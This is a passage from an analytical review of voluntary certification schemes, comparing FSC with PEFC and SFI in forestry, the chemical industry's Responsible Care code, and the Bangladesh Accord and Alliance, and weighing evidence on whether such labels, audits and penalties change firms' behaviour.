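Learning what a label means takes time, and is more worthwhile for buyers who purchase a lot. If reading and comparing two forestry standards takes $500 worth of work, a shopper buying one plank will never do it, but a chain buying a million planks would spend only a twentieth of a cent per plank. Harbaugh and colleagues therefore say that their model suits consumer goods better than raw materials and intermediate products, whose buyers have strong reasons to learn what the standards require. This assumption is reasonable, but they do not test it.

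Heyes and colleagues model a market in which one firm sells a product with a strict label, another sells one with a weak label, and an unlabeled product is also available. Shoppers know that one label is stricter, but finding out which takes effort, and they can choose whether to make it. Heyes and colleagues find that reducing the effort required can harm the environment.

Each shopper who learns what the labels mean changes how the two firms compete, and so affects what other shoppers pay. For instance, a firm that knows more of its customers value its strict label may charge more, and some other shoppers may then choose a less green product. Publishing even an accurate guide to labels therefore may not help.

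Professional buyers may understand the labels and still not choose the strict one. A retailer that stocks certified timber mainly to satisfy its customers gains little from paying for the stricter label if those customers can't tell the difference. It has more reason to adopt purchasing rules that distinguish between labels if campaigners are watching what it buys, and shoppers then don't have to compare the standards themselves.

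## Which forestry standard was adopted and how the standards changed

Forestry has had two rival labels, and large buyers that choose between them, for about three decades, which is long enough to check two predictions. One is that the easier label will cover more land. The other is about how strict the industry's standard will be, and researchers disagree on it. In Fischer and Lyon's simulations, the industry association always sets a looser standard when it competes with an NGO label than when it has the only label. Cashore and other political scientists think critics and large buyers can push the association to make its standard stricter.

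### Certified area

PEFC, the international network that includes SFI, covers more forest than FSC. PEFC (2026) reported 296 million hectares at the end of 2025, of which 145 million (49%) were SFI's forests in Canada and the United States. FSC's *2025 Annual Report* (2026) gives 171 million hectares. In Fischer and Lyon's example with evenly spread costs, the industry label attracts five times as many firms as the NGO label. PEFC's lead is much smaller, but that ratio came from assumed costs, so the example predicts only which label will be larger.

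Some forests hold both certificates and appear in both totals. The two schemes began jointly counting this land in 2016. Midland Paper's *Double certification on the rise, joint PEFC/FSC data shows* reports an overlap of more than 69 million hectares, 30 million more than in 2012. The 2012 overlap was therefore about 39 million hectares, which lowers that year's combined total from 375 million to 336 million. By mid-2023 the overlap was about 63 million hectares, according to PEFC's *Facts and figures*. If the overlap has not changed much since, the two schemes now cover about 404 million hectares, roughly a tenth of the world's forest.

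The table gives areas in millions of hectares. Several figures come from *Forest Certification Update 2021* (Fernholz, Bowyer and colleagues, 2021), and the 2025 row uses the overlap from 2023.

| Year | FSC | PEFC | SFI | Certified to both FSC and PEFC | FSC and PEFC, net |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2004 | 51 | 53 | 37 | – | – |
| 2010 | 122 | 220 | 73 | – | – |
| 2012 | 143 | 232 | – | 39 | 336 |
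| 2014 | 180 | 263 | 101 | – | – |
| 2019 | 200 | 325 | – | 93 | about 430 |
| 2020 | 222 | 320 | 152 | – | – |
| 2025 | 171 | 296 | 145 | 63 | about 404 |

FSC and PEFC had certified almost equal areas of forest in 2004. PEFC then grew faster, partly by endorsing existing schemes. It endorsed SFI and a Canadian scheme in 2005 and the American Tree Farm System in 2008. PEFC's 2004 total did not include the 37 million hectares certified under SFI. Its increase to 220 million hectares by 2010 therefore exaggerates how much new land the alternatives to FSC attracted in those years.

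An industry label can raise total improvement only by certifying land that would otherwise have no certificate. The two schemes' combined certified area has fallen since mid-2017, when it was 431 million hectares (PEFC 2018).

The 2014 model does not allow for double certification, because each firm in it chooses whichever label is more profitable. In practice, an owner may sell to one customer who insists on FSC and another who is content with PEFC. Fernholz and colleagues regard double certification as wasteful because the owner pays for two sets of audits of the same forest.

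FSC leads among the businesses that handle wood after it leaves the forest. It reports 68,037 chain-of-custody certificates to PEFC's 13,977, although one certificate can cover several sites and the schemes may count differently. PEFC's larger certified forest area therefore does not show that printers, furniture makers and shops prefer its label.

### Why FSC stopped growing

*Seeing the trees for the forest* (Depoorter and Marx, 2022) compiled data on FSC's certified area in each country from 2000 to 2019, partly from archived web pages. The area grew by an average of 18% a year until 2013 and by only 1.7% a year afterwards. The number of countries with certified forests fell from 87 in 2010 to 80 in 2019.

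In a dozen countries, including Poland, Sweden, Croatia and the United Kingdom, FSC had little left to gain because it already covered 45% to 100% of the forest. Some countries with large forests, such as Angola, Myanmar and the Democratic Republic of the Congo, had no forest certified under either scheme. Owners there would have to change their practices more to qualify, but they have less money to do so and mostly do not sell to customers who ask for a label.

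Canada and the United States had the most effect on FSC's total area, since they held a third of it and it wasn't growing in either country. Fernholz and colleagues report that Canada's FSC area fell from 62 million hectares in 2014 to 48 million in 2020. They attribute the fall to disputes over logging in northern forests and the protection of caribou, and to a revised national standard. They also estimate that 168 million hectares in Canada were certified under some scheme, out of at most 175 million that were ever likely to be. If so, at most 7 million hectares of that land were uncertified, and at least half of the 14 million hectares that left FSC must have had a certificate from a rival scheme.

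Elsewhere, the FSC losses that Depoorter and Marx connect with PEFC were small. Six of the eight certificate holders in South Korea, most of them public agencies, left FSC in 2018 and 2019. FSC's area there dropped from nearly 400,000 hectares to about 36,000, while PEFC entered the country and certified 450,000. In China, FSC's area fell from 3.4 million hectares in 2014 to about 1 million, and PEFC arrived in 2015 and certified about 6 million. Depoorter and Marx infer from the timing that Chinese forests switched to PEFC, but they do not trace individual forests. Austria's FSC area shrank from 5,000 hectares to 500. These losses add up to less than 3 million hectares, under 2% of FSC's total.

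Counting departures, however, understates how much a rival shrinks the NGO label's membership, because it leaves out owners who would have joined FSC without an alternative. In Fischer and Lyon's evenly spread example, a rival reduces the number of firms with the NGO label by nearly half. If both labels had existed from the start, those firms would never have joined the NGO label, so they would not be counted as departures. This may have happened in France, where PEFC certifies 30% of the forest and FSC only 0.2%, but nobody knows how many PEFC-certified owners would have accepted FSC's terms rather than gone without a label.

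FSC also grew in some places where PEFC was strong. In Finland, PEFC covered nearly all the forest in the early 2000s. FSC began to expand there in 2012 and reached about 7%, mostly on land that kept its PEFC certificate. In Chile, PEFC once had three or four times as much land as FSC, but by 2019 FSC had overtaken it, again largely through double certification.

FSC's certified area grew after 2019, reaching 226 million hectares by mid-2021, and Russia accounted for half of the increase. The area then fell to about 160 million hectares by the end of 2024, and FSC reports that it rose 7.4% in 2025. The main cause of the fall was probably Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022, after which both schemes excluded Russian and Belarusian timber. FSC had certified 56 million hectares in Russia in 2020, as well as much of the forest in Belarus, so losing the two countries would account for nearly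 all of the fall.

PEFC, which had 31 million hectares in Russia in 2020, lost land too. Its European area fell from 118 million hectares (PEFC, 2019) to 82 million at the end of 2025, and its statistics no longer include Russia and Belarus. It has done better outside Europe, where PEFC's *Statistics, facts & figures* (2025) reports an increase of 6 million hectares under SFI in 2024 alone.

### What owners wanted from a certificate

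Forest ownership strongly affects which standard is adopted. Depoorter and Marx report that PEFC tends to lead where many small private owners hold the forest, as in France and Austria, and FSC where the state owns more of it. In Croatia, for example, the state owns 71% of the forest and has certified 95% of that share with FSC. Certificate sizes fit this pattern. In 2020 the average FSC forest certificate covered about 125,000 hectares and the average PEFC certificate about 27,000, even though one certificate can cover a group of small owners.

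Cost is the most likely reason. *Forest certification and sustainable forest management* (Thorning and Mark-Herbert, 2024) reviews studies in which cost is among the biggest barriers to certifying, particularly for small owners. Price premiums are often modest and may apply only to the better logs. Companies in these studies certify largely to show customers that they are responsible, which is of little benefit to a family that sells a few truckloads of pine every decade.

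But ownership can't explain PEFC's lead in Canada, where provincial governments administer most of the forest. PEFC's schemes still covered 134 million hectares there in 2020, compared with 48 million for FSC. Large public holdings make it easy to certify a lot of land at once, under whichever scheme the government and the logging companies prefer.

Export markets affect whether owners certify at all. Countries with FSC forests export, on average, 50 times as much wood by value as countries without any. Some of that gap must reflect the size of their forests, so changes over time within one country are better evidence. Bolivia's FSC area grew to more than 1.8 million hectares by 2007, helped by a forest law similar to FSC's rules and by buyers in Europe and North America. Western demand then fell in the 2008 financial crisis, Chinese demand grew, and a new government replaced the independent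 forest regulator with an agency that lacked the capacity to enforce the rules. By 2019, FSC covered barely 1% of the country's forest. Western demand and regulation weakened at about the same time, so it is hard to say how much each contributed to the decline.

Governments can also pay for certification or require it. Vietnam offered forest managers about $4.30 a hectare from 2012, and its FSC area rose from 15,000 hectares to more than 200,000 by 2019. Gabon's president announced in 2018 that loggers without FSC certificates would lose their permits by 2022. Governments can withdraw support just as quickly. *Indicator sustainable forestry*, from the German environment agency (Umweltbundesamt), attributes a marked drop in Germany's certified share in 2024 mainly to the state of Hesse's decision to withdraw more than 340,000 hectares of its forest from FSC. That is almost as much land as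 FSC lost in its near-collapse in South Korea.

Forest owners care about who writes the rules as well as how much the rules cost them. Lawson and Cashore studied JD Irving, a family-owned Canadian timber company that managed about 2 million hectares and sold wood to Home Depot. Campaigners had criticized its clearcutting and pesticide use. Most of its competitors in the north-eastern United States hesitated or backed industry schemes, but Irving chose FSC, partly to set itself apart. It got land certified in New Brunswick in 1998 and in Maine in 2000.

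Irving later withdrew from FSC in Canada's Maritime provinces but stayed with it in the American Northeast. The two regions had similar forests, but the committees that wrote their standards differed. In the Northeast, companies and environmental groups had worked together before, and a respected landowner that had certified early mediated between them. In the Maritimes, opponents of pesticide spraying had felt shut out of public decisions for decades, and they saw FSC as a way to restrain the industry. Lawson and Cashore conclude that Irving left because it felt excluded from writing the rules. Most large forest companies in the region used ISO 14001, a general environmental management standard with no forestry rules. Firms in Fischer and Lyon's model compare only prices and costs, so the model does not include exclusion from rule-writing as a reason to leave.

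### Retailers' rules and the LEED dispute

The British hardware chain B&Q was the first large retailer to give preference to FSC wood. Campaigners had attacked it over tropical timber in the early 1990s. Its staff found 25 different sustainability claims on products in its stores, and some suppliers could not name the country their timber came from. By 2002, 80% of its wood products came from FSC sources. Alan Knight, who had led its timber buying, said that B&Q had to replace its whole supplier base over about ten years and would probably never have started if it had known this would be necessary.

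IKEA adopted a gentler rule, aiming in each country to buy at least as large a share of FSC wood as FSC had of the local market. In the early 2000s that meant half of its wood in Sweden and 3% in the United States. This rule rewards owners of FSC-certified forests where there are already many of them but does little to persuade other owners to certify. IKEA therefore also graded its suppliers on a four-step scale. The second step required a written plan for avoiding illegal timber and timber from protected areas, and the fourth required FSC certification. By September 2002 all its suppliers had reached the second step.

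In this case, a customer set increasingly strict requirements and could drop a supplier that stopped improving. Defenders of labels that are easy to earn hope that firms will improve in the same way, but an industry label with a fixed standard doesn't put this pressure on its members.

Home Depot gave preference to FSC wood "or equivalent" and had much more trouble finding it. The chain bought 87% of its wood in the United States, where FSC's share of the supply was about 3%. At first it took whatever certified wood suppliers offered, and ended up with stock that sold slowly. It then asked the makers of its best-selling products to get certified. The words "or equivalent" also gave the industry-sponsored SFI a reason to make its standard look equivalent to FSC's, because companies certified under it could then supply one of the biggest timber buyers in the country.

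Other buyers accepted every major scheme. Time Inc. and other large paper customers gave their American suppliers until the end of 2005 to increase their supply of certified paper, and a rush to certify followed. FSC gained too, with 13 new forest certificates covering 4.6 million hectares that year. Fernholz and colleagues infer from this that certification grows fastest when buyers stay neutral between schemes, and urge buyers to stay neutral. The episode shows that FSC can still grow when buyers accept competing schemes. However, it is only one example, and Fernholz chaired the board of the foundation behind the American Tree Farm System, one of the schemes that neutrality would help.

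The green-building standard LEED was long disputed over whether it should treat forestry labels equally. Builders qualify for LEED by collecting points, and for years certified wood earned a point only if it carried FSC's label. The rule created demand for FSC timber even among clients who had never heard of FSC. Timber companies and SFI's supporters lobbied for their wood to count, and in 2016 the US Green Building Council opened an alternative route that accepts SFI and other schemes endorsed by PEFC. Builders can now earn the same point with FSC's strict label or an easier one, and will normally buy the cheaper timber.

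### What the sponsors changed

Different ways of tightening a standard can affect loggers very differently. Suppose a scheme requires companies to have a policy on protecting streams. The sponsor could have an outside auditor check that the policy exists, replace the policy with a compulsory unlogged strip along every stream, or, where a strip is already required, widen it from 10 metres to 20. Only the new or wider strip leaves more trees standing, while the audit adds paperwork and may catch a company that ignores its own policy.

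SFI changed most in the first of these ways. AF&PA revised its standard five times between 1998 and 2002. It introduced outside audits, made some performance measures compulsory, and handed control of the standard to a separate 15-member board. A third of the members came from the industry, a third from environmental groups, and a third from universities, loggers, small landowners and other forestry professionals. The audit criteria became more specific about what companies must and must not do. By 2002, SFI's procedures looked much more like FSC's than they had in 1995. A representative of Conservation International, which then helped to govern SFI, called the improvements a victory for FSC, but said that even the environmental groups that acknowledged them did not think SFI was anywhere near FSC's level.

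The sociologist Christine Overdevest, who studied certification in the United States and Sweden, sees these changes to SFI's institutions as a race to the top. According to Lawson and Cashore, SFI turned many of its flexible rules into systematic ones and shared some of its authority, while FSC made some of its principles more acceptable to industry. If both descriptions are right, the two standards converged, and the effect on forests depends on which standard changed more and how much land each covered.

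Between 2008 and 2016, FSC's standards in the United States became stricter rather than moving steadily towards its rival's, according to Depoorter and Marx's summary of a study by Devin Judge-Lord, Constance McDermott and Benjamin Cashore. The researchers distinguished a standard's prescriptiveness, meaning whether it contains compulsory requirements such as performance thresholds, from its policy settings, meaning what those requirements demand. In the stream example, making the strip compulsory changes the prescriptiveness, and widening it changes the settings. FSC became stricter in both respects and did not lose area in the United States over those years. Because both measures concern substantive requirements, this is better evidence of tighter limits on forestry than a new audit rule would be.

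Cerutti and colleagues found that FSC's standards in Cameroon became less stringent between the first certificate in 2006 and mid-2009, while its certified area there grew. Given Bernstein and Cashore's dilemma, one would expect this of a strict scheme that needs members. But the study covers only one country at the start of certification, and a new scheme may relax its rules to get established whether or not it has a rival.

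FSC has found it harder to agree on limits than on procedures, as its attempts to protect intact forest landscapes (large areas with little human disturbance) show. It tested locally adapted rules for these areas in Brazil, Canada, Peru and the Republic of Congo. In 2025, after a motion at its General Assembly, its secretariat proposed a new approach because the old one took too much work to repeat across many landscapes. The same assembly debated 49 motions and passed 16, including measures to protect forests of high conservation value and to advance digital tracking of timber. FSC has also begun to revise its basic principles and criteria, which will affect every national standard.

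*A Multi-Level Approach for Assessing the Trends and Impacts of Forest Certification* (Kadam, 2022) compares successive editions of the FSC and SFI standards, from the mid-1990s to 2015, with three sets of forestry guidelines that groups of governments had agreed on. Kadam sorted the contents of all five into common ecological and socio-economic categories and tracked how the categories changed between editions. Both labels moved closer to the guidelines, and he suggests that FSC may have led the others to change their ecological criteria. SFI's changes followed its shift from a purely industry-run programme to an independent organization.

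Kadam compared general principles and criteria rather than the detailed national rules. This method can show that a standard has begun to cover biodiversity, but two standards could cover it equally well on paper while one allowed far more logging. His results therefore support the view that the standards converged in the subjects they cover, but do not show whether their actual limits converged.

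There is less evidence on how PEFC's requirements have changed. Thorning and Mark-Herbert report that PEFC's benchmark for national schemes has more than 300 criteria, while FSC works from ten principles with criteria under each. These counts do not show which system is stricter. Because PEFC endorses separate national schemes, its standards could also tighten in one country and loosen in another.

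### Competition, campaigns or law

For SFI, these findings support ratcheting more than dilution, at least in procedures. AF&PA began with self-reporting and within a few years accepted outside auditors and outside board members. The case for dilution is that FSC made early concessions to industry, that its standards were less stringent in Cameroon, and that LEED came to give easier labels equal credit. FSC's stricter rules in the United States count against a general dilution, but they aren't evidence that a lax rival makes a strict label stricter, because FSC's environmental members may have wanted those rules anyway.

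Fischer and Lyon's prediction compares the standard an association sets alongside an NGO label with the one it would set alone. FSC existed before SFI, so SFI's rise from a low starting point doesn't show what the industry would have done without FSC, and therefore doesn't refute the prediction. AF&PA might have written a stricter standard in 1994 if it had had the market to itself, though this is hard to believe given the pressure from campaigners.

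The effects of campaigns and competition are difficult to separate because the same groups were behind both. They founded or supported FSC, publicized SFI's weaknesses and pressed retailers to demand FSC wood. SFI added outside audits in 1998, and Home Depot committed to FSC wood in 1999, so the commitment itself cannot have caused the audits. Criticism of SFI's self-reporting had been building since at least 1996, and AF&PA may also have anticipated the retailers' rules. Without that criticism, a second label would probably have changed SFI little, since few buyers would have known or cared how the two differed.

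The European Union's rules against illegal timber, which took effect in 2013, and South Korea's 2017 rules both recognize certificates as evidence that wood is legal. South Korea accepts both FSC and PEFC certificates. Such rules give every scheme a reason to cover legality and tracing, but not to go further, which might make the standards more alike even if the sponsors ignored each other. The convergence that Kadam found could also come from the governments' guidelines rather than from rivalry, although his suggestion that FSC moved first on ecology favors rivalry as the explanation.

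The best test would be to compare FSC's standard in a country where it grew large without an industry rival with its standard elsewhere. *Confronting Sustainability* (Cashore, Gale and colleagues, 2006) found that competing schemes had emerged in every country where FSC had gained some support, so no such country seems to have existed at the time.

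## Whether certified firms behave differently

Fischer and Lyon assume in their models that a certified firm improves by as much as its standard requires. To test that, researchers have to estimate what certified firms would have done without the label.

### The selection problem

Suppose certified forests lose 1% of their tree cover a year and other forests lose 3%. The label may have prevented two-thirds of the loss, or the owners who applied may have been careful ones who would have lost only 1% anyway and certified because it cost them little. Bernstein and Cashore expected such owners to join a strict scheme first. Selection can also make a label look worse than it is. Companies with bad reputations have the most to gain from a respectable mark, and if many of them join, certified firms may pollute more than others even if the label reduces their pollution.

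Researchers commonly use two remedies, often together. One is to match each certified forest with an uncertified one that has similar slopes, roads and past clearing. The other is to compare changes in forest loss rather than levels. If annual loss falls from 1.2% to 1.0% in certified forests and from 1.3% to 1.2% in their matches, the estimated effect of the label is the difference between the two falls, 0.1 percentage points. Neither remedy helps if something unrecorded changed at the same time. For example, a new manager who cares about wildlife might both apply for a certificate and log less.

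### Deforestation, wildlife and logging practice

Isman (2024), in *Three essays on the economics of voluntary certification*, reviews studies that compare forests in this way. Most find no significant effect of certification on deforestation or forest degradation, including studies of Cameroon, the Peruvian Amazon and Sweden. Studies of Indonesia and the Congo Basin are exceptions. In the Indonesian study, Miteva and colleagues estimated that FSC certification reduced deforestation by about five percentage points between 2000 and 2008.

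The studies also disagree about which forests get certified. Some find that certified forests were already better managed than average before certification, while others find no difference or faster tree loss beforehand. So researchers can't correct for selection the same way everywhere.

Certification may have a small benefit even when a study finds no statistically significant effect, particularly where few forests are certified. As Isman points out, most of these studies measure only tree cover. FSC's rules also cover safety equipment for loggers and the rights of local people, which satellite images don't show.

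Satellites also miss animals. In a 2024 article in *Nature*, Joeri Zwerts and colleagues compared seven FSC-certified logging concessions in Gabon and the Republic of Congo with seven uncertified ones, using 1.3 million camera-trap photographs of 55 mammal species. Mammals appeared more often in the certified concessions, and the difference was greatest for species weighing more than 10 kilograms and for threatened ones such as forest elephants and gorillas. Logging roads let hunters into the forest, so a company that closes old roads and controls hunting could plausibly make this much difference without felling fewer trees. But there was no camera data from before certification, and with only 14 concessions, it is hard to rule out that the certified companies were already better managed.

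Researchers have studied industry labels much less than FSC's, partly because only FSC publishes its audit results, according to Isman. Kadam tested SFI's fibre-sourcing standard, which certifies how a mill buys its wood rather than how an owner manages a forest. In the state of Georgia, the forestry commission surveys logged sites and records how fully loggers followed its recommended practices. Kadam mapped the area each mill draws wood from and examined whether loggers followed the practices more closely where certified mills' areas overlapped.

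He found a positive association, with qualifications, after allowing for likely similarities between neighbouring areas. This is encouraging for an industry-founded label, because a mill's rules can reach small owners who would never pay for their own certificate. But large companies run many certified mills, and they might have demanded better logging without SFI. Kadam also compared countries and found a positive association between FSC certification and biodiversity, measured by the share of species under threat. That evidence is weaker still, because countries that certify a lot of forest differ from the rest in many other ways.

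### A stricter rule for intact forests

A change in a standard is a better test because it affects some certified firms much more than others. In 2014 FSC's members voted to protect intact forest landscapes, which cover at least 500 square kilometres each. From January 2017, the default rule required certified companies to preserve at least 80% of the intact forest in each unit they managed. FSC later allowed exceptions.

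Isman and three co-authors studied the rule's effects in publicly owned forests that governments lease to companies, mainly in Russia, Canada and the Congo Basin. Between 2011 and 2015, certification grew at about the same pace in leases with a lot of intact forest and leases with none. After 2015, it fell in the leases with a lot of intact forest and kept growing in those with none. The statistical evidence that the rule caused this difference comes from Russia, and the researchers call it suggestive. The pattern fits Fischer and Lyon's model, in which a sponsor that tightens its standard loses the firms with the highest costs.

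To see whether the rule protected forests, the researchers compared 58 leases certified in 2013 with several hundred that were not. They used each lease's status before the vote so that later departures would not distort the comparison. They estimate that the rule reduced the annual loss of intact forest by at least 0.7 percentage points, compared with a baseline of about 3%.

That effect is substantial, but the maps give only one average rate of loss for the years before the vote, so the researchers could not check whether the two groups were already diverging. They also found that tree cover loss inside the intact areas did not fall and, if anything, rose. A forest stops being intact when a road cuts through it, so companies may have moved their roads without felling fewer trees, but the researchers do not settle on an explanation.

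The audit records are less encouraging. By 2020, about 15 of the 58 leases had failed to keep 80% of the intact forest shown on the previous map, and nine of those had failed even a relaxed version of the rule. The available audit reports for the nine mention no major violation connected with intact forest. (Some of the loss may have occurred on parts of a lease that the certificate did not cover.)

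In another lease, auditors did record a major violation, after finding evidence of clear-cutting in documents and NGO reports rather than in the field or on satellite images. The company kept its certificate by updating its plans and procedures. The next year, auditors found logging in intact forest elsewhere on the lease and again accepted new procedures as a correction. FSC did not require the company to make up for the forest it had damaged.

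### How strict the auditors are

Companies can choose which auditor they pay for an FSC certificate. Every auditor awards the same label, so buyers have no reason to pay more for wood that a strict auditor approved. Isman measured how much this matters using more than 6,000 annual observations of forests in the Americas and much of Asia from 2015 to 2019. She also surveyed forest managers about the fees they paid.

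A long list of violations could mean a strict auditor or a careless company. Isman therefore adjusted for the characteristics of each forest and for the possibility that less compliant companies pick more lenient auditors. All else being equal, she estimates that the most lenient auditor reports only about a third as many violations as the strictest. When FSC's accreditation body inspects an auditor, the auditor reports roughly twice as many violations.

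On average, companies would pay over $4,000 more, or around 40% of a typical fee, for an auditor that reports about 20 percentage points fewer of their violations. They value staying with a familiar auditor nearly as much, so they don't switch constantly.

Stricter auditing involves the same trade-off as a stricter standard. For example, 100 certified forests might have 10 violations each. If auditors report 3 violations per forest and all the forests stay certified, companies correct 300 violations. If auditors report 5 and 80 forests stay, the total rises to 400. If they report 9 and only 30 stay, it falls to 270. As the auditors' minimum strictness rises, total improvement first rises and then falls.

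Isman's simulations have this hump shape. Doubling the minimum strictness of auditing would increase the violations reported in certified forests by 13%, and only 4 percentage points more of the forests would drop out. Total reported violations, counting dropouts as zero, peak at 12% above today's total when the minimum is about 2.6 times its current level. Beyond about 3.5 times the current level, so many forests leave that the total falls below today's.

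FSC can't order an auditor to be strict, but its accreditation body can suspend one. The table shows what Isman predicts would happen if the body suspended the most lenient auditors, or if those auditors could instead be made as strict as the next most lenient in each region.

| Auditors affected | Forests certified, if suspended | Violations reported, if suspended | Forests certified, if made stricter | Violations reported, if made stricter |
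|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most lenient | −5.9% | +2.5% | −1.2% | +0.7% |
| Two most lenient | −12.9% | +3.7% | −5.9% | +3.3% |
| Three most lenient | −15.1% | +4.9% | −10.7% | +7.9% |

Suspending auditors drives out more forests because the forests' managers have to find a new auditor, and some give up instead. Those who stay often end up with a much stricter auditor than the one they lost, so suspending only the worst one or two auditors does more good overall than making them slightly stricter.

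These predictions assume that the price premium stays the same and that reported violations lead to real improvements. The second assumption is doubtful where auditors accept a new procedure as a correction, as they did in the intact-forest case. Still, the results suggest that FSC could enforce its existing rules more strictly without losing so many members that forests would suffer.

### An industry code without sanctions

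The best-studied industry scheme is Responsible Care, a code of conduct for American chemical companies. A gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984 and damaged the whole industry's reputation. By 1990, 14% of Americans had a favourable opinion of chemical companies, down from 30% ten years earlier. The industry's trade association, now called the American Chemistry Council, responded by launching Responsible Care in the late 1980s. It made participation a condition of membership, as AF&PA later did with SFI.

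*The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities* (Lenox, 2004) discusses three weaknesses of industry codes. Poor performers may join to hide among better ones (adverse selection), members may do little after joining (moral hazard), and firms may benefit from a reputation that others worked to improve (free riding).

Responsible Care was open to all three. Its six codes listed more than 100 management practices, but these specified procedures rather than cuts in pollution. Companies set their own targets and assessed their own progress each year. The association, whose approach a board member described as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", could expel companies that persistently ignored the codes, but it expelled none for at least the first decade.

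King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, tested the programme with data that factories have had to report to the US government since 1987. They covered 3,606 facilities belonging to about 1,500 firms up to 1996. They weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity, so a pound of arsenic counted for far more than a pound of rubbing alcohol, and compared each facility's emissions with the level expected for its size and line of business.

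Members tended to be larger and better known than other firms, and they polluted more than similar firms in the same line of business. The usual worry about selection is the opposite, that only the cleanest firms join. Because members polluted more, they also had plenty of cheap improvements to make and might have been expected to improve faster.

King and Lenox's main estimates show members improving more slowly than non-members. The difference was no longer significant when they compared each firm only with itself over time. This method is less vulnerable to hidden differences between firms, but it relies on the few firms that joined or left during the period to detect an effect. King and Lenox sensibly conclude that there is no sign of a benefit, and do not claim that the programme did harm. Members may also have reported their emissions more carefully than non-members, which would make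 them look dirtier.

The industry as a whole cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by almost half. Improvement sped up after 1990, but only among non-members. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have drawn critics' attention to companies outside it.

Membership seems to do more for safety than for pollution. Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2014), in *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation*, cite later research that accounted for firms' decisions to join and covered the years 1988 to 2001. It found that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by about 16% but reduced accidents by an estimated 0.7 to 3 a year per 100 plants, depending on the method. Companies have their own reasons to prevent accidents, since an explosion can destroy their plant and kill their staff, whereas routine emissions mostly harm the neighbours. A weak code may be enough to spread good practice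 where companies already want to improve.

The programme may also have helped the chemical industry by reducing the harm that one company's accident does to other companies. Barnett and King, in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors*, found that this harm grew after a major crisis in the industry and shrank after the industry set up its self-regulatory body. A trade association can therefore have good reason to keep a code that does little to reduce pollution.

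### When Responsible Care added outside audits

Campaigners were unimpressed by self-assessment. In 1992 the Public Interest Research Group, an American consumer organisation, telephoned 192 member facilities and asked nine questions about policies that the programme required them to make public. Only 58% responded, and 17% of those answered every question. The association introduced reviews by industry peers in 1996, but when the group repeated the survey in 1998, only a quarter of facilities were able and willing to provide the information.

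As legal requirements expanded, the share of Responsible Care that went beyond them also fell, from 87% in 1988 to 25% by 2002, according to Quality Digest. That year the association approved compulsory certification by independent auditors. Members had to begin in 2005, complete a first round by the end of 2007 and renew every three years.

Critics of self-regulation had wanted this change, but it had little measurable effect. Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019), in *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, compared members with other chemical plants before and after the change, using data on 821 plants from 1996 to 2010. They found no discernible average effect on emissions. Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2018), in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, found no significant effect on accidents at 1,136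 facilities over the same years.

Li and her co-authors were more hopeful in their 2014 paper. They cited a draft in which certification did reduce pollution, and suggested that audits help where a programme is failing but add little where it already works. The published study of emissions did not find that reduction, which left their suggestion with half its evidence. The audits checked whether a company had the required management system, so a plant could presumably pass without polluting less. By 2005, members also had less to gain from rules that mostly repeated the law.

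The American Chemistry Council's own figures look better. Its *Responsible Care Safety By The Numbers* (2026) reports a 24% reduction in the most serious class of process accidents and record-low employee injury and incident rates for the third year in a row. But the figures cover only members, so they can't show whether members improved more than other companies did.

### Two schemes for Bangladesh's garment factories

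In April 2013 the Rana Plaza building near Dhaka collapsed and killed more than 1,100 people, most of them garment workers. Clothing companies responded with two five-year safety schemes. Neither put a label on clothes, but they came close to an experiment comparing rival sponsors, because both inspected factories in the same industry and country at the same time.

The Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh was a contract between two global union federations and, eventually, more than 200 brands, most of them European. Unions and companies had equal numbers of seats on its steering committee, and the International Labour Organization provided a neutral chair. The Alliance for Bangladesh Worker Safety had fewer than 30 members, mostly North American retailers such as Walmart and Gap. Its board included outsiders, but no union was a party to the agreement.

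The Accord and the Alliance both published inspection results for individual factories and required members to stop buying from factories that refused to make repairs. The main difference was that unions could take an Accord brand to binding arbitration if it failed to meet its obligations, but had no such power over Alliance members. Unions brought two cases in 2016 and settled both, one of them for $2.3 million, most of which went towards repairs.

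When the Alliance closed at the end of 2018, it reported that its factories had completed 93% of the required repairs. Around the same time, the Accord reported about 90% across roughly 1,600 factories, more than twice as many as the Alliance had. On these figures, the company-led scheme did as well as the union-backed one.

The figures aren't conclusive, though. Each scheme counted its own repairs, and a replaced fire door could count as much as a strengthened column. Dropping a factory that refused to cooperate removed its unfinished repairs from the total. Some factories supplied members of both schemes, so the Alliance could take credit for repairs that the Accord had also demanded. And Alliance companies knew that campaigners would compare them with the Accord, so their record doesn't show what they would have done without a stricter rival.

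A randomised trial by the economist Laura Boudreau gives firmer evidence on a narrower question. It covered 84 factories that supplied Alliance members. In a randomly chosen group, the Alliance began enforcing a Bangladeshi law that requires joint safety committees of workers and managers. Those factories complied with the law more fully than the others, and their safety indicators improved slightly. Random choice removes the selection problem, so these differences can be attributed to the Alliance's enforcement.

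### Audits, penalties and publicity

In *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation*, an article published by the Tuck School of Business, King argues that effective industry programmes use pressure from NGOs or the threat of regulation to discipline members. He adds that they need clear and impartial evaluation, often by third parties. The evidence supports the first point better than the second. Outside audits made no measurable difference to Responsible Care, and FSC's auditors seem to have missed or excused a good deal of logging in intact forest. But FSC's auditors reported about twice as many violations when someone inspected the auditors themselves, so auditors can become stricter when they have something to lose.

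In a theoretical chapter, Isman shows that adding an accreditor can make society better off only if buyers are sophisticated enough to take notice of it or the law requires accreditation. She also concludes that an accreditor should not be a profit-maximizing company.

Penalties have a better record, though the evidence comes from few cases. King and Lenox contrast Responsible Care with the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which American nuclear companies set up to inspect their own plants. Joseph Rees, who studied the institute, considered it highly successful at reducing the risk of accidents. It twice passed its findings to the government regulator, which ordered a shutdown in one case. The institute also had few members and faced little economic competition, so the threat of a shutdown may not fully explain its success. In Bangladesh, a factory that refused repairs could lose its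 largest customers under either scheme.

The effect of publicity is harder to assess. The chemical industry's emissions fell by almost half in the decade after the government began publishing them for every large plant, including plants whose owners didn't belong to Responsible Care. Public data probably put pressure on non-members as well, although tighter laws must also have contributed to the fall. FSC publishes its audits, but few timber buyers are likely to read them, and the audits can omit clear-cuts.

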